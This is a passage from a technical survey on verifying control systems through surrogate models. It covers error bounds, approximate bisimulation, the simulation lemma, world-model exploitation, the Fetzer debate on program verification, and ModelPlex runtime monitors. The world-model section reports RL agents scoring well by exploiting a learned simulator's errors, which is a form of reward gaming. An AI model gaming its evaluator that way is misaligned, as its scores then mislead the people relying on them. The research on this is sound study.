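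Next, the engineer tries to prove that x never falls below zero. This is also true of the original system, but the proof fails for the surrogate. N is zero at x = 0, so the surrogate's velocity there can be anything from −0.0625 to 0.0625. If the disturbance stays at −0.0625, a trajectory that starts at 0.5 reaches zero after about 3.2 units of time and keeps falling. This counterexample is spurious, since the true solution is still about 0.19 at that moment.

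The usual response is counterexample-guided refinement, in which a program makes the surrogate more accurate after each false alarm and tries again. Here, this process would never end. With k chords of equal width, ε is 1/(4k²), so ten chords reduce it to 0.0025. But N is still zero at x = 0, and the surrogate can move downwards there at speed ε. Ten chords delay the spurious crossing to about 23 units of time, which is enough to prove that x stays above zero for 20 units, but no number of chords is enough to prove that x always stays above zero.

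Restricting d to one side of zero does help, and the two original chords are enough. The curve −x² bends downwards, so a chord between two of its points never lies above it. The error f(x) − N(x) is therefore always between 0 and 0.0625, and the engineer can restrict d to that range. The theorem still holds, because its proof only requires d(t) to lie in the certified range. Below 0.5, the surrogate's velocity is now at least −0.5x, so in the worst case x shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. Lifting both chords by 0.03125 and halving ε would have the same effect.

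The two claims differ in how much error they can tolerate. At 0.65, the true velocity could change by more than 0.4 before the first claim might fail. At zero, the true velocity is exactly zero, so the second claim can't be verified if the model allows for any downward error. A property that the original satisfies by a wide margin will often still hold in a rough surrogate. If the original only just satisfies a property, the surrogate may need a better description of its error rather than a smaller error. Verifiers already use separate upper and lower limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark called LinearizeNN, which uses a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The task is to check that the network's output stays between a linear function plus a lower margin and the same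 function plus an upper margin.

### Is the simplification worth it?

Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow*, a mature tool that handles nonlinear equations directly by approximating them with high-order polynomials. They used both to try to prove that six small models were safe.

| Model | Variables | Flow* | Neural abstraction with SpaceEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | safe, 1.3 s | safe, 215 s |
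| Steam governor | 3 | safe, 62 s | safe, 219 s |
| Exponential | 2 | failed after 1,034 s | safe, 308 s |
| Water tank | 1 | no result | safe, 49 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 2 | no result | safe, 19 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 2 | no result | safe, 59 s |

On the jet engine, Flow* was about 165 times faster, so there was little reason to use a piecewise-linear model for a smooth and fairly simple equation. Flow* failed on the exponential model because its error grew too large before the time limit. The last three models contain roots, such as the square root in the water tank's equation x' = 1.5 − √x. The slope of a root becomes infinite at zero, so these models are not locally Lipschitz, which would require their slopes to stay limited around every point. Flow* relies on slopes, but the network could handle these models because it needs only the values of f.

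Almost all of the 215 seconds for the jet engine went into relating the surrogate to the original, with 194 spent certifying the error bound and 19 on training. The surrogate itself was easy to analyse, as intended, and SpaceEx computed its reachable states in 1.8 seconds.

Abate and colleagues also compared their networks with a traditional mesh of triangles. For the jet engine, the error bound was 1.33 for a mesh of eight pieces and 0.11 for networks with an average of nine. It was 0.083 for a mesh of 128 pieces and 0.058 for networks with 61. The comparison probably favours the networks somewhat, because the mesh's bound came from a general formula based on triangle size, which can overstate the actual error, while a solver checked the networks' bounds directly. A fine enough mesh would be more accurate than the networks, but it would have too many pieces for SpaceEx.

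Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, asked whether affine pieces are the right choice. They also tried a simpler type of network, whose output is constant in each region, and a smooth nonlinear type built from the S-shaped sigmoid function. They computed the reachable states over one unit of time with a tool suited to each type, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives averages for two of their models. The error bound is the sum of the bounds for the individual variables.

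| Model | Type of surrogate | Error bound | Regions | Time for reachable states | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | constant | 1.97 | 73 | 16 s | 33 s |
| | affine | 0.12 | 24 | 4.4 s | 86 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 266 s | 368 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 16 s | 232 s |
| | affine | 0.80 | 8 | 0.13 s | 21 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.35 | 1 | 30 s | 133 s |

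Constant pieces are the simplest, but on these two models the reachable states took longer to compute with them than with affine pieces. Edwards and colleagues attribute this to the larger errors, which make the calculation harder. Constant pieces did best on the smallest models, but they are harder to train because a step function is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The sigmoid networks were the most accurate but slow to analyse. Their one clear use was to replace an equation that Flow* cannot handle with a smooth nonlinear one that it can.

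Affine pieces were a reasonable compromise. Edwards and colleagues used only these for their largest model, a water tank with six variables. Runs took 426 seconds on average, including 0.26 seconds in SpaceEx. They also tightened the error bounds region by region, since the largest error often occurs in only a small part of the space. This would not have helped with the second claim in the example above, because the error on the left-hand chord is no smaller than on the right-hand one.

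### How far the methods reach in 2026

Since certification took so much of the time, Mathiesen and colleagues replaced the solver in 2025. Their program divides the region into boxes and approximates f in each one by an affine function that matches f's value and slopes at the centre, with proven bounds on the approximation error. Comparing the network with an affine function is much easier than comparing it with f. If the program finds an apparent violation, it computes f itself at that point. If the true error there is within ε, the violation is spurious and the program splits the box in two. This refinement is more likely to end than the one for x' = −x², because a small enough box removes the spurious violation wherever the true error is strictly below ε.

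For a spacecraft model with seven variables and a network with three layers of 64 neurons, the new method certified the error bound in about 95 seconds, while dReal had not finished after an hour. For the one-variable water tank and a network of the same size, the new method took 0.56 seconds and dReal took 459. These times don't include the calculation of reachable states, which may now be the bottleneck. A network with 192 neurons may have far more regions than the small ones that Abate and colleagues gave to SpaceEx, and they note that tools for hybrid automata are designed for models that rarely have more than a hundred modes.

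Mathiesen and colleagues also certified a network with about 67,000 parameters as a surrogate for one with 4.2 million, which had learned the Lorenz system, a well-known chaotic model, from data. Proving that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.6 took 89 hours and used more than 3.5 million boxes.

Tools can handle much larger networks when they check a network without the system it controls. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included questions about how an image classifier with 138 million parameters responds when some or all of the pixels change slightly. The scoring strongly favours soundness, since a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty.

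Even here, the proof usually concerns an idealised network that computes with exact numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds them. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges would have to accept both answers. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the conditions exactly, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can still affect the result in cases very close to the boundary.

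The competition's LSNC-ReLU benchmark is an example of researchers choosing what to verify based on tractability. It concerns the stability of a small drone controlled by a neural network. The drone's equations contain trigonometric functions, so the designers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate the equations, leaving the ReLU as the only nonlinearity. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the benchmark does not add a disturbance to cover the difference between the approximation and the equations, as a neural abstraction would. Without a bound on that difference, a stability proof applies only to the approximation.

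Verification problems that include both a controller and the system it controls are still small. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 such problems. It says that remaining difficulties prevent the verification of very large networks in real-world use. New methods still use linear pieces. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) encloses the nonlinear equations of a system controlled by a neural network in tight linear bounds. An optimiser then computes a set that contains every reachable state.

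One problem in the competition is about a car with adaptive cruise control. The model has six variables, and the controller has five layers of 20 neurons each. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the tools must prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. A proof covers every starting position and speed in the stated ranges, but only for cars that obey the given equations, in which the air-drag coefficient is 0.0001.

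## How small modelling errors grow over time and under selection

Most surrogates, unlike a neural abstraction, have no built-in disturbance to cover the errors in their equations. An engineer who simulates a car usually runs a single set of equations and expects the car to behave roughly the same way. The simulated path may stay close to the real one without ever matching it exactly. To apply a proof about the simulation to the car, the engineer also has to bound how far the two paths can drift apart.

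### Exponential growth

Suppose that the real system follows x' = f(x), that the surrogate follows y' = N(y), and that both start in the same state. As before, f and N differ by at most ε at every point of the region. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of N, which means that N's values at two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. The gap between the paths, g(t) = |x(t) − y(t)|, can grow for two reasons. The equations differ, which adds at most ε to its rate of growth. Once the states differ too, N assigns them different velocities, which adds at most L × g. Together:

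g' ≤ |f(x) − N(x)| + |N(x) − N(y)| ≤ ε + L × g

The gap starts at zero. By Grönwall's inequality, a standard result about differential equations, it can never overtake the solution of g' = ε + L × g. So after time T, as long as both paths stay in the region,

g(T) ≤ (ε/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the bound is about 0.017 at T = 1, 1.47 at T = 5 and 220 at T = 10. If the state is a number between 0 and 1, the bound is vacuous at T = 5, because two such numbers can't differ by more than 1. Making the surrogate ten times more accurate (ε = 0.001) only delays the time at which the bound reaches 1.47 from T = 5 to about T = 7.3.

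The bound is pessimistic for many systems, but no tighter bound holds for all of them. *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs* (2026) points out that the linear system x' = Lx attains it. For example, suppose the surrogate is y' = y and the real system is x' = x + 0.01, both starting at zero. The surrogate stays at zero, so its error at time T is exactly 0.01(e^T − 1).

*Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) proves a sharper version that counts only the errors at points the real trajectory visits and gives early errors more weight, because they have longer to grow. In both versions L is a property of the surrogate, so an engineer can calculate it without knowing the real equation, but finding ε still requires knowing f.

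One way to stop the growth is to measure the real state from time to time and restart the surrogate from there. With a perfect measurement after every unit of time, the gap in the example never exceeds 0.017. This works for predictions during operation, but no measurements are available for a proof made beforehand. When the surrogate restarts from its own predictions instead, *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs* guarantees only the exponential bound.

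### Systems in which errors die out

L limits how fast two paths can separate, but ignores whether they separate at all. In some systems any two paths approach each other, as when two cups of coffee at different temperatures both cool to the temperature of the room. Such systems are called contracting. If the distance between any two of the surrogate's paths shrinks at a rate of at least c, the term L × g in the derivation becomes −c × g. The bound is then

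g(T) ≤ (ε/c)(1 − e^(−cT))

which is always below ε/c. The table compares the two cases for ε = 0.01.

| Time | Largest gap, L = 1 | Largest gap, contracting with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.0063 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 220 | 0.0100 |

The two surrogates have equally accurate equations, so an engineer cannot judge from ε alone how far to trust a simulation. *Learning-based Robust Motion Planning with Guaranteed Stability* (2021) derives the exponential bound for a robot that follows a planned path, but notes that the bound is no longer useful at long times and so turns to contraction theory.

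A pendulum clock is an intermediate case. After a small push, the pendulum returns to its usual swing, but nothing corrects the time the clock has gained or lost. *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs* proves that, for surrogates that settle into a similar cycle, the error grows in proportion to the number of cycles, because only timing errors accumulate.

### A safety margin wider than the error

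Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, developed a general method for proving that two systems stay close for ever. Computer scientists call two systems bisimilar if each can match every step of the other and an observer sees the same thing from both. Physical systems rarely match exactly, so Girard and Pappas allow the observations to differ by up to a fixed distance r. An approximate bisimulation pairs states of one system with states of the other under two conditions:

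1. The observations from two paired states are at most r apart.
2. Whatever step one system takes from a paired state, the other can take a step that leads to another pair.

If every permitted starting state in each system has a partner in the other, the two systems can start in paired states and always move to paired states. Their observations can therefore stay within r of each other.

Checking every pair of states is impossible for a continuous system, so Girard and Pappas look for a bisimulation function, which assigns a number to each pair. The number must be at least the distance between the two systems' observations. Whenever one system moves, the other must also have a move that keeps the number from increasing. The number's starting value therefore limits the distance at all later times. For linear systems, a computer can find such a function by solving a matrix equation.

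Everything the real system does stays within r of something the surrogate can do, so if the surrogate always stays more than r away from the unsafe states, the real system never enters them. Bisimulation also works in the other direction. If the surrogate can get more than r deep into the unsafe set, the real system can become unsafe too. If the surrogate can come within r of the edge but never gets more than r inside, the bound doesn't determine whether the real system is safe. The same reasoning works with a Grönwall bound for a limited time. In the earlier example with L = 1, a margin of 0.02 is enough for one unit of time, but for five units the margin would have to exceed 1.47.

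Girard and Pappas tried this on a linear system with 100 variables, in which deviations grew in six directions and died out in the other 94. They first built a surrogate from the six unstable directions. It took less than a second to analyse, but r was larger than the margin, so they could not conclude that the original was safe. They add that this surrogate might have been enough if the unsafe states had been further away. A surrogate with ten variables was accurate enough and took about four seconds to analyse, compared with 51 for the full system. r could stay finite because both surrogates discarded only motion that dies out.

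Engineers can also allow for a margin of error when they design a controller. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) tightens the safety requirement by the simplified model's error bound, finds a controller that meets the stricter requirement on that model, and converts it into a controller for the original system.

### Random systems

Gusts of wind and sensor noise make many systems partly random, so a surrogate has to predict probabilities instead of a single path. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. If a robot can only drop a cup or hold on to it, and the probability of a drop is 0.011 for the robot and 0.010 for its surrogate, the distance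 is 0.001.

Suppose that for every state and action, the real system's and the surrogate's distributions over the next state are at most δ apart. The effect on the risk of failure over T steps follows from an argument called coupling, in which one imagines running both systems side by side:

1. Both start in the same state, and the same policy controls both.
2. Their distributions for the next state overlap in at least 1 − δ of the probability. One can therefore draw the two next states together so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − δ, while each system still follows its own distribution.
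3. The chance that they first separate at any given step is at most δ, so the chance that they have separated within T steps is at most Tδ.
4. If they have not separated, either both have failed or neither has. Their chances of failure therefore differ by at most Tδ.

With δ = 0.001 and T = 200, the difference is at most 0.2. Even if the surrogate provably fails at most 1% of the time, the real system could fail up to 21% of the time. Keeping the added risk below one percentage point would require δ to be below 0.00005.

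Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap from step to step. At least a share 1 − δ of it survives each step, so the difference after T steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T. In the example, this gives 0.18 instead of 0.2. After 1,000 steps it gives 0.63, while Tδ has reached 1, the largest possible difference, so that bound is no longer informative. Linear growth also appears when the surrogate replaces a continuous random system with a grid of cells. The error bound in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks as Formal Abstractions of Structured Stochastic Processes* (2015) includes a term proportional to the number of steps times the cell width, so halving the width allows twice as many steps for the same error from that term.

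δ is harder to keep small than ε, so the linear growth of this bound is less of an advantage over the exponential growth of the Grönwall bound than it seems. Total variation distance depends on how much two distributions overlap, not on how far apart their outcomes are. Without noise, the distributions of two next states that differ by 0.01 do not overlap, so δ is 1. If both systems have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the same difference gives δ = 0.04, and the bound becomes vacuous after 25 steps, when Tδ reaches 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

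Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, apply this kind of bound to a small drone. They train a policy on a surrogate in which the drone instantly takes on any tilt the policy commands. In the full model, a separate controller produces the tilt with a lag. They bound δ at each step by a constant times the expected tracking error, then add up the steps. If the controller removes a fixed share of the remaining error at every step, the total has a limit that depends on how much the policy changes its commands over the whole flight, but not directly on the flight's length. The guarantee therefore gradually weakens to nothing if the drone keeps manoeuvring.

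The test task was to reach a target without crossing a line. The drone crossed the line only with slow and weakly damped controllers. With the other settings, it did not cross from any of 100 starting conditions. The simulated equations contain no random disturbance, however, so even a slight lag could make δ equal to 1. The experiment is evidence that better tracking makes transfer safer, but it does not test the size of the bound.

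### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from rewards, and researchers usually care about the total reward as well as the risk of failure. Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma (2002) limits the error in that total. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, a discrepancy of δ can change the expected reward after t steps by at most tδ. Summing over T steps gives a total error of at most δT(T − 1)/2, or 19.9 out of a possible 200 for δ = 0.001 and T = 200. This limit grows roughly with the square of T because early deviations can affect all later rewards.

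The usual version has no fixed end. It discounts a reward t steps ahead by a factor γ^t, which makes roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. When the surrogate's rewards are exact, the original lemma limits the error to γδ/(1 − γ)². For δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99 this is 9.9, out of a maximum total of 100. For γ = 0.999 it is 999 out of 1,000, which is practically vacuous. Lobel and Parr trace the problem to the original proof, which allows more than 100% of the probability to go wrong over time. Their corrected bound is

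1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

This bound gives 9.0 and 500 in the same two cases, and it is the best possible. In the worst case, the real system stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while the surrogate has probability δ at each step of falling into a state with no reward.

### Uniform error and average error

These bounds hold for every policy, so they still apply to a policy chosen by search. Suppose the surrogate's estimate is never wrong by more than B for any policy. The estimate may be up to B too high for the policy that looks best and up to B too low for the one that is best, so the chosen policy is at most 2B worse than the best one, however many policies the search compared.

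A small average error gives no such protection. Suppose a surrogate scores 1,000 equally good candidate policies, each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The highest of the 1,000 errors averages about 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's score is about 0.32 too high on average. Although the surrogate is unbiased for a policy picked at random, it overestimates the winner because choosing the highest score favours policies with positive errors. With a million candidates, the winner's score would be about 0.49 too high on average.

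When all the candidates are equally good, the only harm is a false forecast. But if one is actually better than the others by 0.2, it ranks first only about 12% of the time, so the search usually misses it.

Real searches are often worse than this because they do not draw candidates at random. A training algorithm adjusts a policy step by step in whatever direction raises its score on the surrogate, and it can follow an error in the surrogate as easily as a real improvement. The policy may end up in states that were rare in the data, where the surrogate's average error is a poor guide to its actual error.

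*Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (2022) shows that sampling can also mislead without any optimisation. Suppose a surrogate merges many states into one cell, and a tenth of those states lead directly to disaster. Someone who samples the cell evenly will estimate the risk on the next step at 10%, which is correct on average across the cell. But if every path from the starting state enters the cell through the dangerous tenth, the real risk over two steps is 100%.

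The same gap can appear in methods that aim for a uniform guarantee. *Neural Vector Field Transformations* (2026) avoids step-by-step errors by learning to translate a system's state into coordinates where the motion has an exact formula. It can then jump to any later time and translate back. For suitable systems, the error does not grow with time if the translation's uniform error is small, but the experiments show that achieving this is the difficult part. *Escaping the Diversity Trap in Robotic Manipulation via Anchor-Centric Adaptation* (2026) applies the Grönwall bound to robot arms. The bound requires the largest error, but the paper's main learning result concerns the expected error, so it needs a separate uniform version of that result to connect the two.

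### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

Reinforcement learning researchers often train policies in a *world model*, here a simulator learned from data that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions. When a policy scores well by taking advantage of the simulator's errors, they call it model exploitation. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned copy of a video game. In the most predictable version of the copy, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting. It scored about 2,100 there and about 190 in the real game, no better than random play. When they made the copy's predictions more random, the trick stopped working reliably, and their best agent scored about 1,100 in the real game.

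*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation is almost unavoidable. It calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the wrong order. Policies can usually vary continuously, for example in how often they turn left. Some small change to some policy then improves its score in the model and worsens it in reality, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. This is true even among policies that are close to the best.

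The theorem does not show that the mistakes are large. The same work therefore asks when the model and reality can rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than η. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen if the number of steps that matter, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ × (1 + η + √((1 − η)² + 4η/δ))

For η = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing δ a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises H only to 101 steps. The limit applies to the worst case, so a particular model may be safe for much longer.

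*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that optimises actions against a learned model. On a task in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright, predicted and actual rewards were close in 30 test episodes. This is probably because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans from the real state at every step, which has much the same effect as restarting a simulation from fresh measurements. The comparison covered one task, and the models for other tasks may be less accurate.

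Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, studied how to repair a world model. They trained models of small mazes on 500 recorded moves each. In 10-by-10 mazes, the models predicted 87.6% of moves correctly. An error in such a model might let an agent pass through a wall and reach its goal in three steps instead of seven. The researchers then showed a judge pairs of paths generated by the model. The judge chose the more realistic path in each pair, and the researchers retrained the model on 1,600 of these choices. Accuracy rose to 93.2% when they picked the paths' starting points at random and to 97.2% when they favoured starting points where the model was uncertain.

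The judge is asked which path is more realistic because a judge asked which is better might prefer the one through the wall. In these experiments, the judge was a program that knew the true rules, though the hope is that people can do the same job. Learning a model from these choices alone took about a million of them to match learning from 1,000 recorded moves. The experiments also measured the accuracy of the repaired models, not whether policies trained in them did better in the real maze.

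### Remedies and their limits

Pessimistic methods penalise a policy for visiting states where the model is uncertain, or keep it close to the behaviour in the data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that this limits exploration and generalisation, which are much of the reason for having a model. In the example of the 1,000 candidates, if the model is equally uncertain about all of them, subtracting 0.3 from every score makes the winner's forecast more realistic but doesn't change which candidate wins. Pessimism improves the choice only if the uncertainty differs between candidates and the method can detect where it is high.

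Robust planning is a stricter form of pessimism. The designer specifies a set of possible models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case score across them. If the set contains the real system, every policy will do at least as well in reality as its worst-case score, however many policies the designer has compared. But a set wide enough to plausibly contain the real system may give every useful policy a poor worst-case score.

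To estimate uncertainty, researchers often train an ensemble of models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Averaging the models' predictions also reduces error. With five models whose errors are independent, the winner in the example is overrated by about 0.14 instead of 0.32. But models trained on the same data tend to make some of the same mistakes. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all five, the winner is still overrated by about 0.25, and the shared error causes no disagreement. Economists face the same problem when several models agree because they share an assumption.

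Collecting real data from the states the policy visits corrects the model errors that the policy exploits, much as VIPER corrects its decision trees. This may be expensive or dangerous for a physical system. Improving a driving model this way, for example, could require many near-crashes. One round is rarely enough, because retraining changes the policy, which may then exploit errors in other states.

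*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a system safe. A model trained to predict rewards may treat two situations as equivalent although only one of them is dangerous. The survey also says that when a world model is used to judge another system, its value as evidence depends partly on how independent it is of that system. Independence also matters for the simplest check on a selected policy, which is to score it again with a model that played no part in the selection. If the new model's errors are independent of the old one's, the second score is right on average, but if both models learned from the same data, the second score may repeat the error that led to the policy's selection.

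## From a formal model to a physical machine

The error bounds in the last two sections compare two mathematical descriptions, and a computer can check them only because it has both. Nobody has an exact description of a physical machine and its surroundings, so no program can search for the point where the equations and the machine differ most.

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising moon. Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

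### Program, model and world

Smith drew a diagram with the program on the left, the world on the right and a model between them. A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program will meet its specification, a formal description of the behaviour its designers want. Since designers write both the program and the specification in terms of the model, the proof covers only the left side of the diagram, between the program and the model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

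Even a simple specification can miss what its author meant. Suppose it requires two numbers A and B whose product is C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably meets it, but someone who enters 14 probably wants 2 and 7. If the author rules out the number 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. Smith valued verification because he thought that trying to construct a proof often reveals such mistakes. The designers at Thule, however, would have had to think of the moon without any reminder from the program or the specification.

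Model theory, a branch of logic, studies how descriptions relate to models. Smith wrote that there is "no theory" of how models relate to the world, and that people don't agree on what one would look like. A simulation can't test that relation because it is built on a model too. Using a system in its real surroundings does test it, but that is not always possible. The missile shield that the United States was planning in 1985 needed an estimated ten million lines of code, and its first realistic test would have been a nuclear war.

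### Fetzer's argument and the replies

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer went further and argued that program verification could not achieve its aim even in principle. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, gives a summary of the argument by three of Fetzer's critics:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee by mathematics how a program will perform.
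2. Mathematics can do this for an algorithm, which is abstract and which no machine can execute, but not for a program that a machine can execute.
3. People gain little and may lose much by trying to guarantee reliability where no guarantee is possible.

Fetzer accepted the summary, as long as readers took the first premise as the view of verification's supporters. He defended the second premise by arguing that a running computer is a physical system of causes and effects. People can learn how such a system behaves only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof.

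Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. Hoare had called programming an exact science because one could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Barwise quoted this passage too, and the mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that Barwise had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words didn't settle the matter, because an "environment" can be either the physical surroundings of a computer or a mathematical description of them, and Hoare's claim is plausible only for the description.

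Ten verification researchers rejected the first premise in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They wrote that Fetzer had cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee, and that his reasoning would also count against most of theoretical computer science. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made the claim in other words. He also denied having called verification useless. He complained that people might pursue it in the false belief that it could guarantee a program's performance. He and the ten researchers were therefore closer on the substance than their tone suggests.

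Bevier and two co-authors, who had summarised the argument, attacked its second premise. They argued that verifiers can describe hardware down to its logic gates, where the difference between a physical gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter. They added that physics would also be impossible if nobody could rely on such a match. In their view, verification is a physical science that makes very accurate predictions. John Dobson and Brian Randell made the more modest claim that a correctness proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

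Barwise thought both sides had a point, and blamed much of the confusion on what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. A theorem about a model is certain, but it applies to the physical object only to the extent that the model fits, and people usually cannot prove mathematically that it does. They can still have good evidence. Sometimes they can explain why the model fits, as engineers can for a computer they built and understand, but more often they trust it because its predictions keep coming true. Barwise considered the usual models of computers better than most in applied mathematics, so a correct proof about a program is normally a reliable sign that the program will compute what it should.

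Barwise was much less confident about whole computer systems, which include users and surroundings. He wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and wishes. Fetzer's second premise seems best read with this difference in mind. It is true of every physical system, but how much it matters depends on the evidence for the particular model. Engineers have tested their models of logic gates extensively, whereas the designers of the Thule system had little experience of what their radar would pick up.

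Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, still test code that the proofs assume to be correct, configurations that the proofs don't cover, and the system's speed. They also test whether verified functions do what people intended, which is the problem in Smith's factoring example. But Paulson doesn't think testing could replace proof. He compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. An experienced motorist can predict from a short drive how an ordinary car will handle on other roads, but successful tests of software don't rule out a failure under conditions that weren't tested.

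### Deriving a monitor from the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for producing a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the machine's behaviour still fits the model used in the safety proof. The method does not attempt to show in advance that the model fits the machine.

The main example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the water level and m the highest level allowed. At least once every T seconds, a controller measures x and chooses a flow f, which is positive to fill the tank and negative to drain it. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f, and the controller may choose any flow from −1 up to (m − x)/T. The upper limit is the flow that would just fill the tank in T seconds, so one can prove that the level stays between 0 and m. The controller in the actual tank can be any program, even an unverified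 one.

A monitor that waited for x to exceed m would be useless, because the tank would already have overflowed. ModelPlex instead checks whether the model can explain each change in the measurements. The safety proof is about every run of the model, but the monitor only has to know whether at least one run leads from the previous measurement to the new one. Answering that directly would mean solving differential equations while the tank is filling. A theorem prover, which is a program that constructs and checks proofs, therefore does most of the work beforehand, with the measurements left as unknowns. It solves the equation and simplifies the question until only arithmetic is left. The conditions that it cannot prove in advance, because they depend on the measurements, become the monitor. For the tank, with x⁺ as the new level and t as the time since the last decision, they are:

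−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T

x⁺ = x + f × t

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ T

The prover may make the conditions stricter as it simplifies them, but never looser. So if the measurements satisfy the simplified conditions, some run of the model is consistent with the measurements.

Suppose that m is 1, T is 2 and the tank is half full, so x is 0.5. The controller may choose a flow of up to 0.25. It chooses 0.2, so the level should be 0.9 two seconds later. If the sensor reads 0.95, the monitor raises an alarm, even though the tank isn't full.

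ModelPlex uses three monitors in each cycle:

- The model monitor compares each new measurement with the previous one, using all the conditions above.
- The controller monitor checks the controller's choice against the model's limits before the valves move.
- The prediction monitor checks whether the level would stay safe until the next decision even if the real tank deviated from the equation by up to a stated amount.

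If a check fails, a fallback action that the designers have already verified, such as draining the tank, replaces the controller's choice.

The prediction monitor is needed because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. Suppose the real inflow can exceed the chosen flow by up to 0.05. A flow of 0.25 could then raise the level from 0.5 to 1.1 in two seconds, so the prediction monitor allows a flow of at most 0.20, which can raise the level to 1 but no higher. This is why the tank was still safe when the sensor read 0.95.

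### What the monitors guarantee

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the machine starts in a permitted state and every pair of successive measurements passes the model monitor, the current state is safe. If the prediction monitor also passes and the deviation stays within the stated bound, every state up to the next decision is safe. Without such a bound, no guarantee is possible, because the machine could do anything between two measurements. The monitors would still detect deviations that show up in the measurements, but the fallback might come too late.

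The guarantee therefore still depends on the deviation being bounded in the physical world and on the sensors being as accurate as the model assumes. Engineers need evidence for both. A monitor also can't check anything its model doesn't describe. At Thule, a monitor would have helped only if its model had implied something about missile echoes that didn't hold for the moon's echoes, such as how fast their source should move.

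Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor that required x⁺ to equal x + f × t would constantly raise false alarms. The designers have to include the expected errors in the model, for example by allowing a small sensor error, and then prove the wider model safe. As with the disturbance in a neural abstraction, a larger allowance covers more real behaviour but makes safety harder to prove.

In a simulation of the tank with decisions every two seconds, the controller monitor caught an unsafe command after 4 seconds and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, water flowed in 0.05 faster than commanded. A monitor that checked only the commands would have missed this, but the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

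The formulas are small enough to evaluate quickly. Mitsch and Platzer's newer software produced controller monitors for a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system with 78, 108 and 163 operators respectively, counting arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. Generating them took 3.3, 23.4 and 2.1 seconds. Among the case studies, only the water tank had a prediction monitor.

### From formulas to machine code

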